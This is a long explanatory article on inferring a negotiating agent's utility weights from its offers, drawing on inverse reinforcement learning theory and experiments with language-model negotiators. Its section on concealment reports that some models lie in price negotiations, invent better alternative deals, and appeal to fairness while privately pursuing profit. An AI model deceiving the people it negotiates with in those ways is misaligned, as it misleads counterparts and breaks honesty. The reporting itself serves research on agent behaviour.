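The oven buyer couldn't determine the seller's weights, partly because she didn't know how fast the agent conceded. More offers would help only if the concessions followed some rule. If the agent can give up a different amount of utility each round, every new offer adds one equation and one unknown, the amount given up in that round. After three thousand offers, the buyer still has two more unknowns than equations. She can only rule out weights under which the agent would have taken back a concession.

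A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine its value. Without a rule for how the negotiator concedes, the weights in its utility function aren't identifiable from its offers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as one of two dangers in inferring an agent's aims from its actions. The other is assuming the wrong *behavioural model* of how the agent turns its aims into actions.

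In a negotiation, the behavioural model has to cover the agent's patience, beliefs about the buyer, bargaining style and any attempt to conceal what it wants, because a difference in any of these can look like a difference in utility.

### Any utility function can fit

The most general version of the problem comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a utility function and a *planner*, which turns the utility function into actions and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. For any behaviour and any utility function, they prove, some planner connects the two. The oven agent's offers therefore have at least four explanations:

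| What the agent wants | How it acts on that |
|---|---|
| A high price, late delivery and a short warranty | It bargains sensibly |
| A low price, early delivery and a long warranty | It always does the reverse of what would serve its wishes |
| Nothing | It makes these offers regardless |
| To make exactly these offers | It always does what it wants most |

All four predict the same offers in every situation, so no further offer can favour one of them.

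Armstrong and Mindermann find that simplicity doesn't single out the first row, which most people would pick because it seems the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the utility function. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the agent's behaviour. The last two rows contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The second row is the first with two signs reversed, which adds very little. The first row may even be longer than the others, because it also has to record where the agent falls short of its own aims. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this for human beings but leave it as a conjecture. For a negotiating program that consists of a utility function and a concession rule, the first row might be just as short as the others, but a tie wouldn't identify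 it either.

This result assumes an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. A buyer who knew that would know every package the agent would accept, and would hardly need its utility function. The result matters more to a principal who wants to know whether its own agent has the right aims. It also matters to a buyer who has seen only three offers and uses the utility function to predict how the agent will respond to packages nobody has mentioned yet, because those predictions depend on the planner she assumes.

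Choosing between these utility functions requires assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. For example, assuming that a seller prefers more money to less rules out every row of the table except the first. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions of this kind, with enough data, will make it possible to infer the rest, but they don't prove it. They point out that people must already share many such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

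### How wrong the behavioural model can be

If the observer has to assume a behavioural model, she needs to know which errors in it are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies the harmless errors for the standard models, assuming unlimited data.

The choice model, in which better packages are more probable, tolerates a wrong consistency parameter β. If the espresso agent chooses with β = 10, an observer who assumes β = 5 will infer weights of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.6 instead of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. They are all twice too large, but dividing them by their total gives the right answer. (She has to let the total vary while fitting. If she requires the weights to add up to 1 from the start, none of her candidates reproduces the agent's choices, and the ratios can come out wrong too.)

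The choice model also finds the agent's best option when the exponential formula is wrong, as long as the agent picks that option more often than any other, but negotiators often don't. An agent may propose its favourite package once and then spend nine rounds proposing packages that it likes less but the buyer might accept. The stricter assumption that the agent always picks its best option fails if the agent picks anything else even once.

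None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, the number that measures patience. Suppose the oven seller is equally happy with $4,600 now or $4,650 one round later. If its limit is r and its discount factor is δ, then

4,600 − r = δ(4,650 − r), so r = 4,600 − 50δ/(1 − δ)

| Assumed discount factor | Implied limit |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | $4,400 |
| 0.90 | $4,150 |
| 0.95 | $3,650 |

A buyer who assumes 0.90 when the truth is 0.95 overestimates the seller's limit by $500.

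In this example, a tiny error about patience would cause only a small error in the limit. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the worst case is much worse for agents that act over many steps and could have any objective. They measure the distance between two objectives from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all courses of action identically. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred objective about 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two have almost nothing in common. Small errors in the observed behaviour can have a similar effect, and an observer with a handful of offers has only a rough picture of the agent's behaviour.

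These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the list of candidates may avoid them, provided the list still includes the true objective. A weighted sum over three issues is a severe restriction, so the oven buyer's errors will probably be closer to those in the table than to the theorem's worst cases, but she is then relying on the weighted sum being right.

### Kindness or fear of refusal

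An offer depends on what the agent wants and on what it thinks the buyer will accept. Suppose a seller has a limit of r and believes the buyer's highest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere between some low figure and H. The asking price with the highest expected gain is then (r + H)/2. A price of $4,700 fits both a seller with a limit of $4,400 that believes H is $5,000 and a seller with a limit of $4,000 that believes H is $5,400. The buyer learns only that r and H add up to $9,400, and she learns nothing more from hearing the same price again.

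Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, studied when an observer can separate a person's preferences from their beliefs about the other side's preferences. Earlier experiments by Gal and colleagues had shown that people often offer more than the minimum the other side would accept. They might be generous, or they might wrongly believe that the other side would refuse a smaller offer.

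In Ficici and Pfeffer's model, each proposer has two sets of weights, one for how much it cares about its own gain and the responder's gain, and one for what it believes the responder cares about. As in the strategic model, the proposer scores each offer by multiplying its value by the believed chance of acceptance. Ficici and Pfeffer prove that, for a single type of proposer, no two settings of these weights produce the same behaviour over all possible offers. When an offer is so good for the responder that the proposer is sure it will be accepted, only the proposer's own preferences affect the score. An observer can therefore learn the preferences from such offers, then work out the beliefs from how the proposer treats offers that the responder might refuse.

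The model was fitted to 536 proposals from 69 people, who traded coloured chips to move across a board. Allowing the proposers to be wrong about the responders improved the fit slightly (p = 0.07), so the proposers' beliefs seem to have been slightly wrong. A version in which everyone believed others shared their own preferences fitted worse than a version with no beliefs. An observer who guesses an agent's beliefs badly may therefore do worse than one who ignores them.

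The proof shows that a modest assumption can be enough, but it needs the model's form to be right and the offers to vary widely. The oven buyer has three offers, none of them obviously too good for her to refuse. The model also leaves out risk aversion, which Ficici and Pfeffer themselves raise as an explanation. A proposer that dislikes risk may make a generous offer even when it knows the chance of refusal exactly.

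An AI agent's kindness may also come from its principal. One participant in Project Deal told his agent that he wanted his coworkers to see him as nice, not as a haggler. A quick discount from that agent would be weak evidence of how much he valued the item.

### The same owner, two opening prices

Project Deal also shows how much an offer can depend on the model that makes it. Anthropic had Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, turned the answers into instructions, and ran the same market four times. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

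Opus first offered a lab-grown ruby at $60, while Haiku offered the same ruby at $40. A buyer who assumed that sellers open at twice their limit would have estimated a limit of $30 from Opus's offer and $20 from Haiku's. Opus sold the ruby for $65 after several buyers bid, and Haiku sold it for $35. One ruby could be a fluke, but Opus also did better on average across the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. It got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12.

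*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models tended to favour either the buyer or the seller, regardless of the situation. For example, GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured buyers, while GPT-4.1-nano favoured sellers.

An observer who measures such a habit has to consider who was on the other side. The buyer's shares that Liang and Xu found for each provider came from models bargaining against copies of themselves, so a large share could mean a tough buyer or a soft seller. Pairing different models helps to separate the two:

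| Pairing | Buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max buys from Qwen3-Max | 91% |
| Qwen3-Max buys from Gemini-3-Pro | 61% |
| Gemini-3-Pro buys from Qwen3-Max | 79% |
| Gemini-3-Pro buys from Gemini-3-Pro | 54% |

Much of Qwen's 91% evidently came from Qwen conceding easily as a seller. Someone who had seen only the first row might have concluded that the buyer had a very low walk-away price.

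Different habits can also lead to similar results. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Each player privately valued most colours at between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip, and everyone valued green at $0.50. They gave the same chips and values to 216 people, two language models and programs that used Bayes' rule to estimate the other players' values. With three colours, people captured 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o captured 62%. But people mostly proposed to swap equal numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for. The Bayesian programs asked for more chips than they offered and had many proposals rejected, but still earned the most.

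Suppose a player offers five blue chips for one green chip. If the player wants to profit, a blue chip must be worth $0.10 or less to it. That inference is sound for the Bayesian programs, which never proposed a trade at a loss, but unreliable for the language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did so fairly often. Both models date from 2024, so today's agents may not share this habit.

### Patience that belongs to the prompt

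Liang and Xu's design explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and prompted patience accounted for most of that 15%. The rest of the variation includes chance and differences between providers, which the calculation left out. Patience therefore has a large effect on the average deal but is a poor predictor of any single deal.

The agents also responded to patience less than theory predicts. When the prompts gave the buyer a discount factor of 0.4 and the seller 0.9, theory predicted a buyer's share of about 13%, but buyers got 40%. With the values reversed, theory predicted 91% and buyers got 71%. An observer who estimated the buyer's discount factor from the 40% share, using the standard formula with the seller at 0.9 and averaging over who proposes first, would mistake the impatient buyer for a patient one with a discount factor of about 0.85 instead of 0.4.

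A firm can also gain by telling its agent that it is more or less patient than it really is. When the firm's true discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better as buyers, on average, if the prompt gave a lower one. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did best as sellers if the prompt gave 0.9. Both agents knew both prompted values in all these negotiations. Liang and Xu didn't test what happens when an agent has to guess the other's patience, as it usually must outside the laboratory.

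In Project Deal, some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on selling prices. They also didn't lower what buyers paid. This experiment and the previous one used different models and very different markets, but together they suggest that instructions about payoffs shape offers more than instructions about tone.

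### Offers that hide something

An agent that expects the buyer to estimate its limit has a reason to make that difficult. Suppose one kind of grinder seller has a limit of $400 and usually asks for $650, while another has a limit of $600 and usually asks for $800. Once the buyer works out which kind she faces, she insists on paying only $20 above its limit.

The seller with the $400 limit gains $20 if it asks for $650. If it asks for $800, the buyer mistakes it for the other kind of seller and pays $620, so it gains $220. Copying the other kind is worthwhile as long as the sale still goes through more than 9% of the time (20/220). But if both kinds ask for $800, that price is equally probable under both limits, so the buyer's posterior is the same as her prior, even if her likelihood is perfect. Game theorists call it *pooling* when every type of agent makes the same offer.

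Pooling breaks down when a seller with a low limit would lose too much by copying one with a high limit. If each round of delay destroys a tenth of the gain, a seller expecting to gain $220 loses $22 by waiting one round, while a seller expecting $20 loses $2. Holding out for several rounds is therefore some evidence of a high limit. The evidence is weaker when the seller is a software agent, because a round may take only seconds and barely reduce its gain.

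When a negotiation covers several issues, an agent can also pretend to care about one of them. Suppose a long warranty costs the oven supplier nothing. Its agent gives up 20% of the price range and half of the delivery range but refuses to lengthen the warranty. A buyer who sets each weight at 1 minus the share conceded gets 0.8 for price, 0.5 for delivery and 1 for the warranty before rescaling. She concludes that a long warranty would cost the supplier $1,250 (1/0.8 × the $1,000 price range). When the agent finally offers it for an extra $300, the deal looks like a bargain. The trick fails if she doesn't want a long warranty.

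Language models try to conceal private information, though not very thoroughly. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the buyer privately knew whether demand for its product was high or low. A buyer with high demand gains by passing for one with low demand, because the seller then expects less. When the researchers classified the agents' reasoning, high-demand buyers were trying to do this in 13.8% of their turns on average, compared with 1.3% for low-demand buyers. Yet when the buyer made the first offer, most buyers revealed their demand immediately. High-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6, very close to their average demand of 80 and 40. The agents also mimicked least when the buyer was impatient, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

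Some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning was about their own profit. Among Google's models, sellers did this 9.3 percentage points more often than buyers, while among Alibaba's, buyers did it 8.7 points more often than sellers. An appeal to fairness may therefore reflect the agent's provider and role more than its aims.

Lying seems to be more common when price is the only issue. *PieArena* (2026) reports that the lie rate of o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, rose from 6.4% in negotiations over several issues to 46.8% in negotiations over price alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 23.3% to 50.4%. This is probably because most arguments about a price rely on costs, deadlines or rival quotes that the other side can't check. *LLM Rationalis?* also reports that some models, especially o4-mini, invented alternatives to a deal. A buyer has particular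 reason to doubt an agent that mentions a better offer elsewhere, because a believable alternative raises her estimate of its walk-away value.

Remarks can also mislead when nobody is trying to hide anything. One participant in Project Deal asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy who would be much happier if he could just get whatever he was negotiating for. The agent then advertised for a bike as "This Weary Cowboy's Last Hope". The plea reflected the owner's sense of humour and was not evidence of a high walk-away price.

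### Watching the same model with known payoffs

The most useful extra assumption is one the buyer can measure. If she knows which model the supplier's agent uses, she can give that model invented payoffs, bargain with it, and record how it turns those payoffs into offers. She can then use that record to estimate the supplier's unknown utilities.

Suppose in 50 such trials the model opens at 1.5 times its limit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the real agent opens at $60, its limit is probably around $40, with an 80% interval from about $35 to $46. She can measure how fast the model concedes, the spread σ and how it responds to her offers in the same way.

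In the trials, the buyer should bargain with the model herself or use the agent that will represent her, because Qwen's results against its own copy were a poor guide to its results against Gemini. The evidence on style and patience also suggests that she should vary the prompted patience more than the tone. Some trials should include an issue that is worth nothing to the model, to test whether it defends such issues anyway. If it does, its refusal to move on the oven's warranty is weak evidence that the warranty matters to the model.

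Learning how an agent behaves before inferring its objective has had mixed results. Skalse and Abate describe a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues that ran into significant practical difficulties. They also cite work by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate behavioural model reduced the error in the inferred objective, so even imperfect trials should still help. An AI negotiator is unusually well suited to such trials because a buyer can run the same model hundreds of times with different payoffs, which she could never do with a human salesperson.

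A principal checking its own agent has more evidence than the offers, because it knows the prompt and can often read the agent's reasoning. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. If she judged her chances from the cards, she expects to win and wants the money. If she judged them from Bob's confident play, she expects to lose and may want to flatter him. Her call is the same either way, but knowing how she reached the decision would show which she wants. This works only if the steps in her reasoning mean what they appear to mean, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose.

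The buyer has no such access, and the main thing she can't reproduce in her trials is the supplier's prompt. If that prompt tells the agent to open at twice its limit, the $60 request implies a limit of $30, which is outside her interval. Running 5,000 trials instead of 50 would make the interval more precise for her own prompt but wouldn't bring it closer to $30. She can repeat the trials with several plausible prompts and treat the prompt as another unknown. If she considers ratios of 1.5 and 2 equally likely, the 80% interval widens to roughly $28 to $44. The supplier may also have retrained the model, or added a program that chooses the prices and leaves only the wording to the model, in which case her trials tested a different negotiator from the one she faces.

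## Choosing the next offer, to learn more and to reach a deal

The buyer can also make proposals of her own and learn from how the agent responds. If she chooses them well, she can learn things that the agent's own offers leave unclear. For the oven, she could try to find out whether the seller cares more about price or delivery, since after three offers the probability that price outranks delivery was only 0.59.

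### Asking about one pair of packages

Suppose getting the oven a week earlier is worth $250 to the buyer and each year of warranty is worth $200. She could ask the agent to choose between two packages:

| Package | Price | Delivery | Warranty | Value to the seller on P, D, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,000 | 3.4 weeks | 48 months | 1, 0.6, 0.2 |
| B | $4,600 | 5 weeks | 48 months | 0.6, 1, 0.2 |

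They are equally good for her, since A costs $400 more and arrives 1.6 weeks sooner. The warranty is the same in both, so the seller's preference depends only on the other two weights:

U(A) − U(B) = 0.4 × (weight of P − weight of D)

With the choice model and β = 20, the agent picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−20 × difference)). Updating the six rankings on its answer gives:

| Ranking | Before | Chance of choosing A | After A | After B |
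|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDW | 0.379 | 0.791 | 0.522 | 0.185 |
| DPW | 0.335 | 0.209 | 0.122 | 0.623 |
| PWD | 0.203 | 0.935 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| DWP | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.146 |
| WPD | 0.012 | 0.791 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| WDP | 0.004 | 0.209 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The probability that price outranks delivery rises to 0.87 if the agent chooses A and falls to 0.22 if it chooses B.

The original estimate's weakest point was its dependence on how fast the agent concedes, and the likelihood of the agent's answer doesn't depend on that speed. When the buyer gave equal weight to two concession speeds, she learned almost nothing from the three offers, and her probability that price outranks delivery was 0.51. The agent's answer would move it to either 0.85 or 0.16.

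If the agent is less consistent than assumed and β is really 5, the answer moves the probability from 0.59 only to 0.69 or 0.49. The agent may also answer strategically, naming whichever package looks like the better starting point for further bargaining, unless the buyer promises to sign the one it picks.

*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) calls this kind of question a comparison query. A value query instead asks for the utility of a single package. An honest answer would contain more information, but the agent has to put a number on its preferences, and the buyer can't tell what scale the number is on. Some negotiators ask about priorities directly. ASTRA, built by Kwon and colleagues, does so early on. If the answer is unclear, it assumes that the other side's priorities are the opposite of its own. It later checks the stated priorities against the other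 side's behaviour.

### How much a question can teach

The buyer can compare possible questions before asking any of them. The *entropy* of her probabilities measures how uncertain she is, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is 0 when she is certain of one ranking and 2.58 when all six are equally probable. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, with each answer weighted by its probability. The buyer expects A with probability 0.57 and B with probability 0.43, so for the question above it is

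1.90 − (0.57 × 1.55 + 0.43 × 1.54) = 0.35 bits

A question with two possible answers yields at most 1 bit. Asking whether the agent prefers $5,000 or $4,600 on otherwise identical terms yields only 0.03 bits, because all six rankings predict the same answer. The original question also yields only 0.03 bits if β is 5.

A program that plans ahead doesn't always make a probing proposal first. In one task in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), an assistant had to find out which of two equally likely preferences a person had. It never opened with a probing proposal when one of the task's weights was −1, but always did when that weight was −2, −3 or −4. A single response raised the average probability the assistant gave to the true preference from 0.5 to between 0.69 and 0.73, and the preference it rated most likely was then correct 81% to 84% of the time.

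The buyer can't tell from the information gain whether she'll get a better deal. To find that out, she has to work out what she would offer with and without the answer.

### Choosing an offer under uncertainty

The agent's latest offer was $5,000, four weeks and a 45-month warranty. Suppose it stays open while the buyer makes a counter-offer. She can then score each counter-offer by how much better it is for her than the agent's offer, times the chance that the agent accepts:

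expected gain = own gain × Σ P(candidate) × P(accept | candidate)

If the agent gives up 0.1 per offer, its next target is 0.7. The simplest assumption is that it accepts any package worth at least that much to it.

| Counter-offer | Buyer's gain | Chance of acceptance if PDW is true | Chance averaged over all rankings | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000, 3.4 weeks, 60 months | $400 | 100% | 38% | $151 |
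| $4,840, 4.36 weeks, 60 months | $320 | 100% | 71% | $229 |
| $5,000, 3.6 weeks, 43 months | $67 | 100% | 92% | $61 |
| $4,600, 5 weeks, 48 months | $200 | 0% | 34% | $67 |

A buyer who treats the most probable ranking, PDW, as certain will make the first counter-offer and expect to gain $400, but that offer has a 62% chance of being refused. The second costs her $80 more but is also acceptable under DPW, which nearly doubles the chance of a deal. Planning with the average weights instead of the top ranking leads to a counter-offer of about $5,000, 4.1 weeks and 60 months. Its expected gain is $161, which is better than the first counter-offer's but worse than the second's.

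ASTRA has a rougher way to guard against wrong estimates. It solves its optimisation problem many times, varying the weight it gives to the other side's score and the score it aims for, and then chooses among the best results. It can still lose points by holding out for offers that are rarely accepted. Against a partner prompted to be greedy, ASTRA earned 24.3 points when it reached a deal, about the same as against a standard partner. But it walked away from 85% of its negotiations with the greedy partner, so its overall average was only 7.9.

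The buyer's best offer also depends on how fast the agent concedes. If she starts out thinking that losses of 0.1 and 0.2 per offer are equally likely, there is a 56% chance that the agent is on the faster schedule and its next target is only 0.4. She could then propose $4,400, 2.6 weeks and a 36-month warranty, which scores 0.4 for the seller on every issue and so is worth 0.4 whatever the weights are. This package has a 56% chance of gaining her $800, or $448 on average, compared with $280 for the $4,840 package under the same assumptions. If the agent refuses, she has some evidence that it concedes slowly (or that its walk-away value is above 0.4), and she can go back to the $4,840 package.

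### When a question isn't worth a round

A question has no value if the buyer would make the same offer whatever the answer. With the slower pace, her best single offer before asking about A and B is the $4,840 package, and it remains the best if the agent chooses B. If the agent chooses A, the $5,000 package with delivery in 3.4 weeks becomes slightly better, with an expected gain of $209 instead of $206. On average, knowing the answer is worth less than $2 to her, even though it would remove almost a fifth of her uncertainty about the ranking. If waiting another round costs the café more than that, she shouldn't ask.

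Learning the pace would be worth much more. If the buyer initially considers the two paces equally likely, knowing the true one would let them choose the better of the $800 and $320 proposals and gain about $100 more on average.

Questions can also reveal the buyer's own preferences. By calling A and B equally good, she tells the agent that she would pay $250 for each week saved. *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014) reports two experiments in which making the first offer usually helped when the issues were purely competitive. It became a disadvantage when the offer revealed that both sides wanted the same outcome on some issue, because the other side could exploit that information. For example, if the oven supplier also preferred quick delivery, its agent could still demand $400 for it.

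The other side may also limit how many proposals she can make. *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* (2016) describes "curious" agents that pretend to negotiate so they can collect data for later deals. It suggests rules against them, including a limit on the number of proposals and a ban on leaving without an agreement.

### Several packages at once

The buyer can avoid using a round on the question by making both packages real offers. Suppose she offers the agent a choice between $5,000 with delivery in 3.4 weeks and $4,600 with delivery in five weeks, both with the full 60-month warranty. Either deal would gain her $400. An agent with the PDW ranking accepts the first, and one with the DPW ranking accepts the second. The chance of a deal is therefore 71%, the same as for the $4,840 package, but her expected gain is $286 instead of $229. Because the agent chooses according to its own priorities,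 she doesn't have to find a compromise that suits both rankings.

These figures assume that the agent accepts every offer at or above 0.7 and none below. If the chance of acceptance instead rises gradually, passing 50% at 0.7 with the same steepness as the choice model with β = 20, the pair is worth about $156 and the best single offer about $127, so the pair is still better, but by less.

*Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments that tested this approach on people. Negotiators who opened with a choice of packages got better results for themselves than those who opened with a single package, partly because recipients saw them as more sincere about reaching an agreement. Those who offered a choice also came across as more cooperative. Joint results improved too, because a set of packages is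 more likely to include one that the recipient finds attractive.

*The Negotiator's Dilemma*, a Program on Negotiation guide based partly on these experiments, adds that recipients of several packages made less aggressive counter-offers and ended up with slightly less than recipients of a single offer. Two packages worked about as well as three.

The guide's own example shows how easy it is to misread a choice. A manager offers a job candidate three packages that she values equally:

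| Package | Salary | Remote days per week | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | 1 | 3 years |
| B | $95,000 | 1 | 2 years |
| C | $90,000 | 2 | 1 year |

The candidate, who originally wanted a one-year contract, likes B best but says the salary is too low. His complaint suggests that salary matters to him. But by choosing B over A, he gave up $5,000 in salary for a contract one year shorter, so the length evidently matters to him too. The guide, however, says his response makes it clear that he is flexible about remote work and contract length and cares more about salary. The manager should treat his choice and his remark as separate pieces of evidence.

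The Program on Negotiation's *How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations* suggests giving points to every option to build packages of equal value when the issues have no obvious price. A negotiator who much prefers London to New York might give London 100 points and New York 50, then look for packages with about the same total.

The evidence that offering a choice increases joint gains is less consistent than the evidence that it helps the person offering. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, describe the effects on joint gains in the Leonardelli experiments as largely mixed. They studied the broader practice of making offers that cover more than one issue. Their meta-analysis found that more frequent use of these offers was associated with higher joint gains, even after accounting for how much information the two sides shared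 openly. Individual studies of spontaneous use had found positive, negative or no relationships with joint gains.

Yao and colleagues argue that packages are informative because they show what the other side asked for on one issue compared with what it could have asked for on another. A series of offers on price alone can only show which prices the other side prefers. In a study of senior managers, those who frequently made multi-issue offers understood the other side's priorities better if they also considered each package as a whole. Managers with low trust in the other side used such offers more, presumably because packages let them exchange some information without stating their priorities.

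Offering two packages should keep its arithmetic advantage with an AI negotiator, as long as the agent can compare them and is allowed to accept either. The benefit of looking sincere is less certain, because it depends on how the recipient judges the person making the offer. The order of the packages may also sway a language model, so the buyer should test both orders in her trials.

### Holding one's own utility fixed

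Hindriks and Tykhonov gave their learning agents a strategy that makes one offer at a time and doesn't need to know the chance of acceptance. The agent opens with its own best package. After each reply, it accepts if the other side's offer is worth more to it than its own last or next one. Otherwise it looks at all the packages that are about as good for itself as its previous offer and proposes the one with the highest estimated utility for the other side:

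next offer = the x that maximises ū(x), subject to |U_own(x) − τ| ≤ δ

Here τ is the utility the agent currently aims for, δ is a small tolerance, and ū(x) is the other side's utility for package x, averaged over the posterior. If no package at that level improves the offer for the other side, the agent lowers τ by a fixed step and searches again.

Some people bargain this way without a computer. Yao and colleagues cite Pruitt and Lewis, who observed negotiators trying various options at one level of profit before moving to a lower one. Pruitt later found that people could reach good joint results this way without understanding the other side's priorities at all.

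The buyer gives up little by using this strategy, because until she lowers τ, every new offer is about as good for her as the last. But the strategy ignores part of what she knows, because ū(x) depends only on the average weights. Two packages can have similar averages even if one is far more likely to be accepted. Suppose the oven buyer wants to gain $320. The strategy ranks $5,000, 3.72 weeks and 60 months (average utility 0.666) above the $4,840 package (0.658). But the agent would accept the first only under PDW, which has a probability of 38%, and the second under PDW or DPW, which together have a probability of 71%.

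Hindriks and Tykhonov compared their learning agents with two others. ABMP decides on its concessions from its own utilities alone. Trade-Off looks for packages similar to the other side's last bid, using public knowledge about the subject of the negotiation, but assumes that the other side gives every issue the same weight. The opponent was always a Trade-Off agent. In a negotiation between a dealer and a buyer over a service, with four issues, 810,000 possible packages and opposed preferences on every issue, the final deals were worth:

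| Dealer's strategy | Utility to the dealer | Utility to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| ABMP | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Trade-Off | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian learning, with or without prior knowledge | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The learning dealer got 0.19 more utility than one using ABMP, and the buyer got 0.20 more. Most of that improvement probably comes from searching for packages that suit both sides, since Trade-Off achieves much of it without learning any weights. Compared with Trade-Off, learning raised the dealer's utility by 0.05 and lowered the buyer's by 0.01. Hindriks and Tykhonov report only one result per strategy for this negotiation, so it isn't clear how much the difference would vary with other preferences or opponents.

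In Hindriks and Tykhonov's job negotiation, where employer and employee wanted the same thing on one of the five issues, the Trade-Off agent made several "unfortunate steps", offers that were worse for both sides than an earlier one. The learning agent with prior knowledge stayed almost exactly on the efficient frontier. But in the ten-issue labour negotiation, the learning agent without prior knowledge also made quite large unfortunate steps. Hindriks and Tykhonov left comparing the learned utilities with the true ones to future work, so the better deals in these tests don't necessarily mean that the estimates were accurate.

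### What the estimates have been worth

Later tournaments run by Baarslag and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Even perfect knowledge of the opponent added only 0.016 to average utility, about a third of what learning added over Trade-Off in the 2008 service negotiation. The tournaments are better evidence for a typical negotiation because they covered many opponents and scenarios.

For language models, the benefit has sometimes been zero or negative. Cosentino and colleagues found that a ranked summary of the other side's priorities raised an informed buyer's average utility by 0.016, which is within the noise, and lowered an informed seller's by 0.044. The exact posterior did little to help the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and Arnold's bargaining agent scored about the same without its estimators. But Konishi and colleagues got more unanimous agreements when they added remarks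 to the offers.

ASTRA's optimisation procedure added only 1.1 points (21.2 against 20.1) when Kwon and colleagues included the negotiations ASTRA walked away from, compared with 3.6 points in negotiations that ended in a deal. The gain can't be credited to the estimate alone, because the procedure also changed how ASTRA chose its offers.

The difference between the 2008 agents and the language models may come from how they used the estimate. Hindriks and Tykhonov's agents put it into a formula that chose the next offer, while the language models received it as text and had to decide how to use it. The reference policy in Zhang and colleagues' tests also calculates its offers. Compared with that policy, the best of the 13 models earned about 77% as much, and a simple rule that closed 30% of the distance to its own limit with each offer earned 43% as much.

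A buyer who wants to use a language model can therefore do the calculation in a spreadsheet and have the model write only the message. Arnold's agent is split in a similar way, with one part choosing the numbers and another the wording. The calculation is most likely to help when there are many issues and the two sides have different priorities. If price is the only issue, the buyer has nothing to trade against it, and the estimate can only help her decide how hard to push and when to stop.
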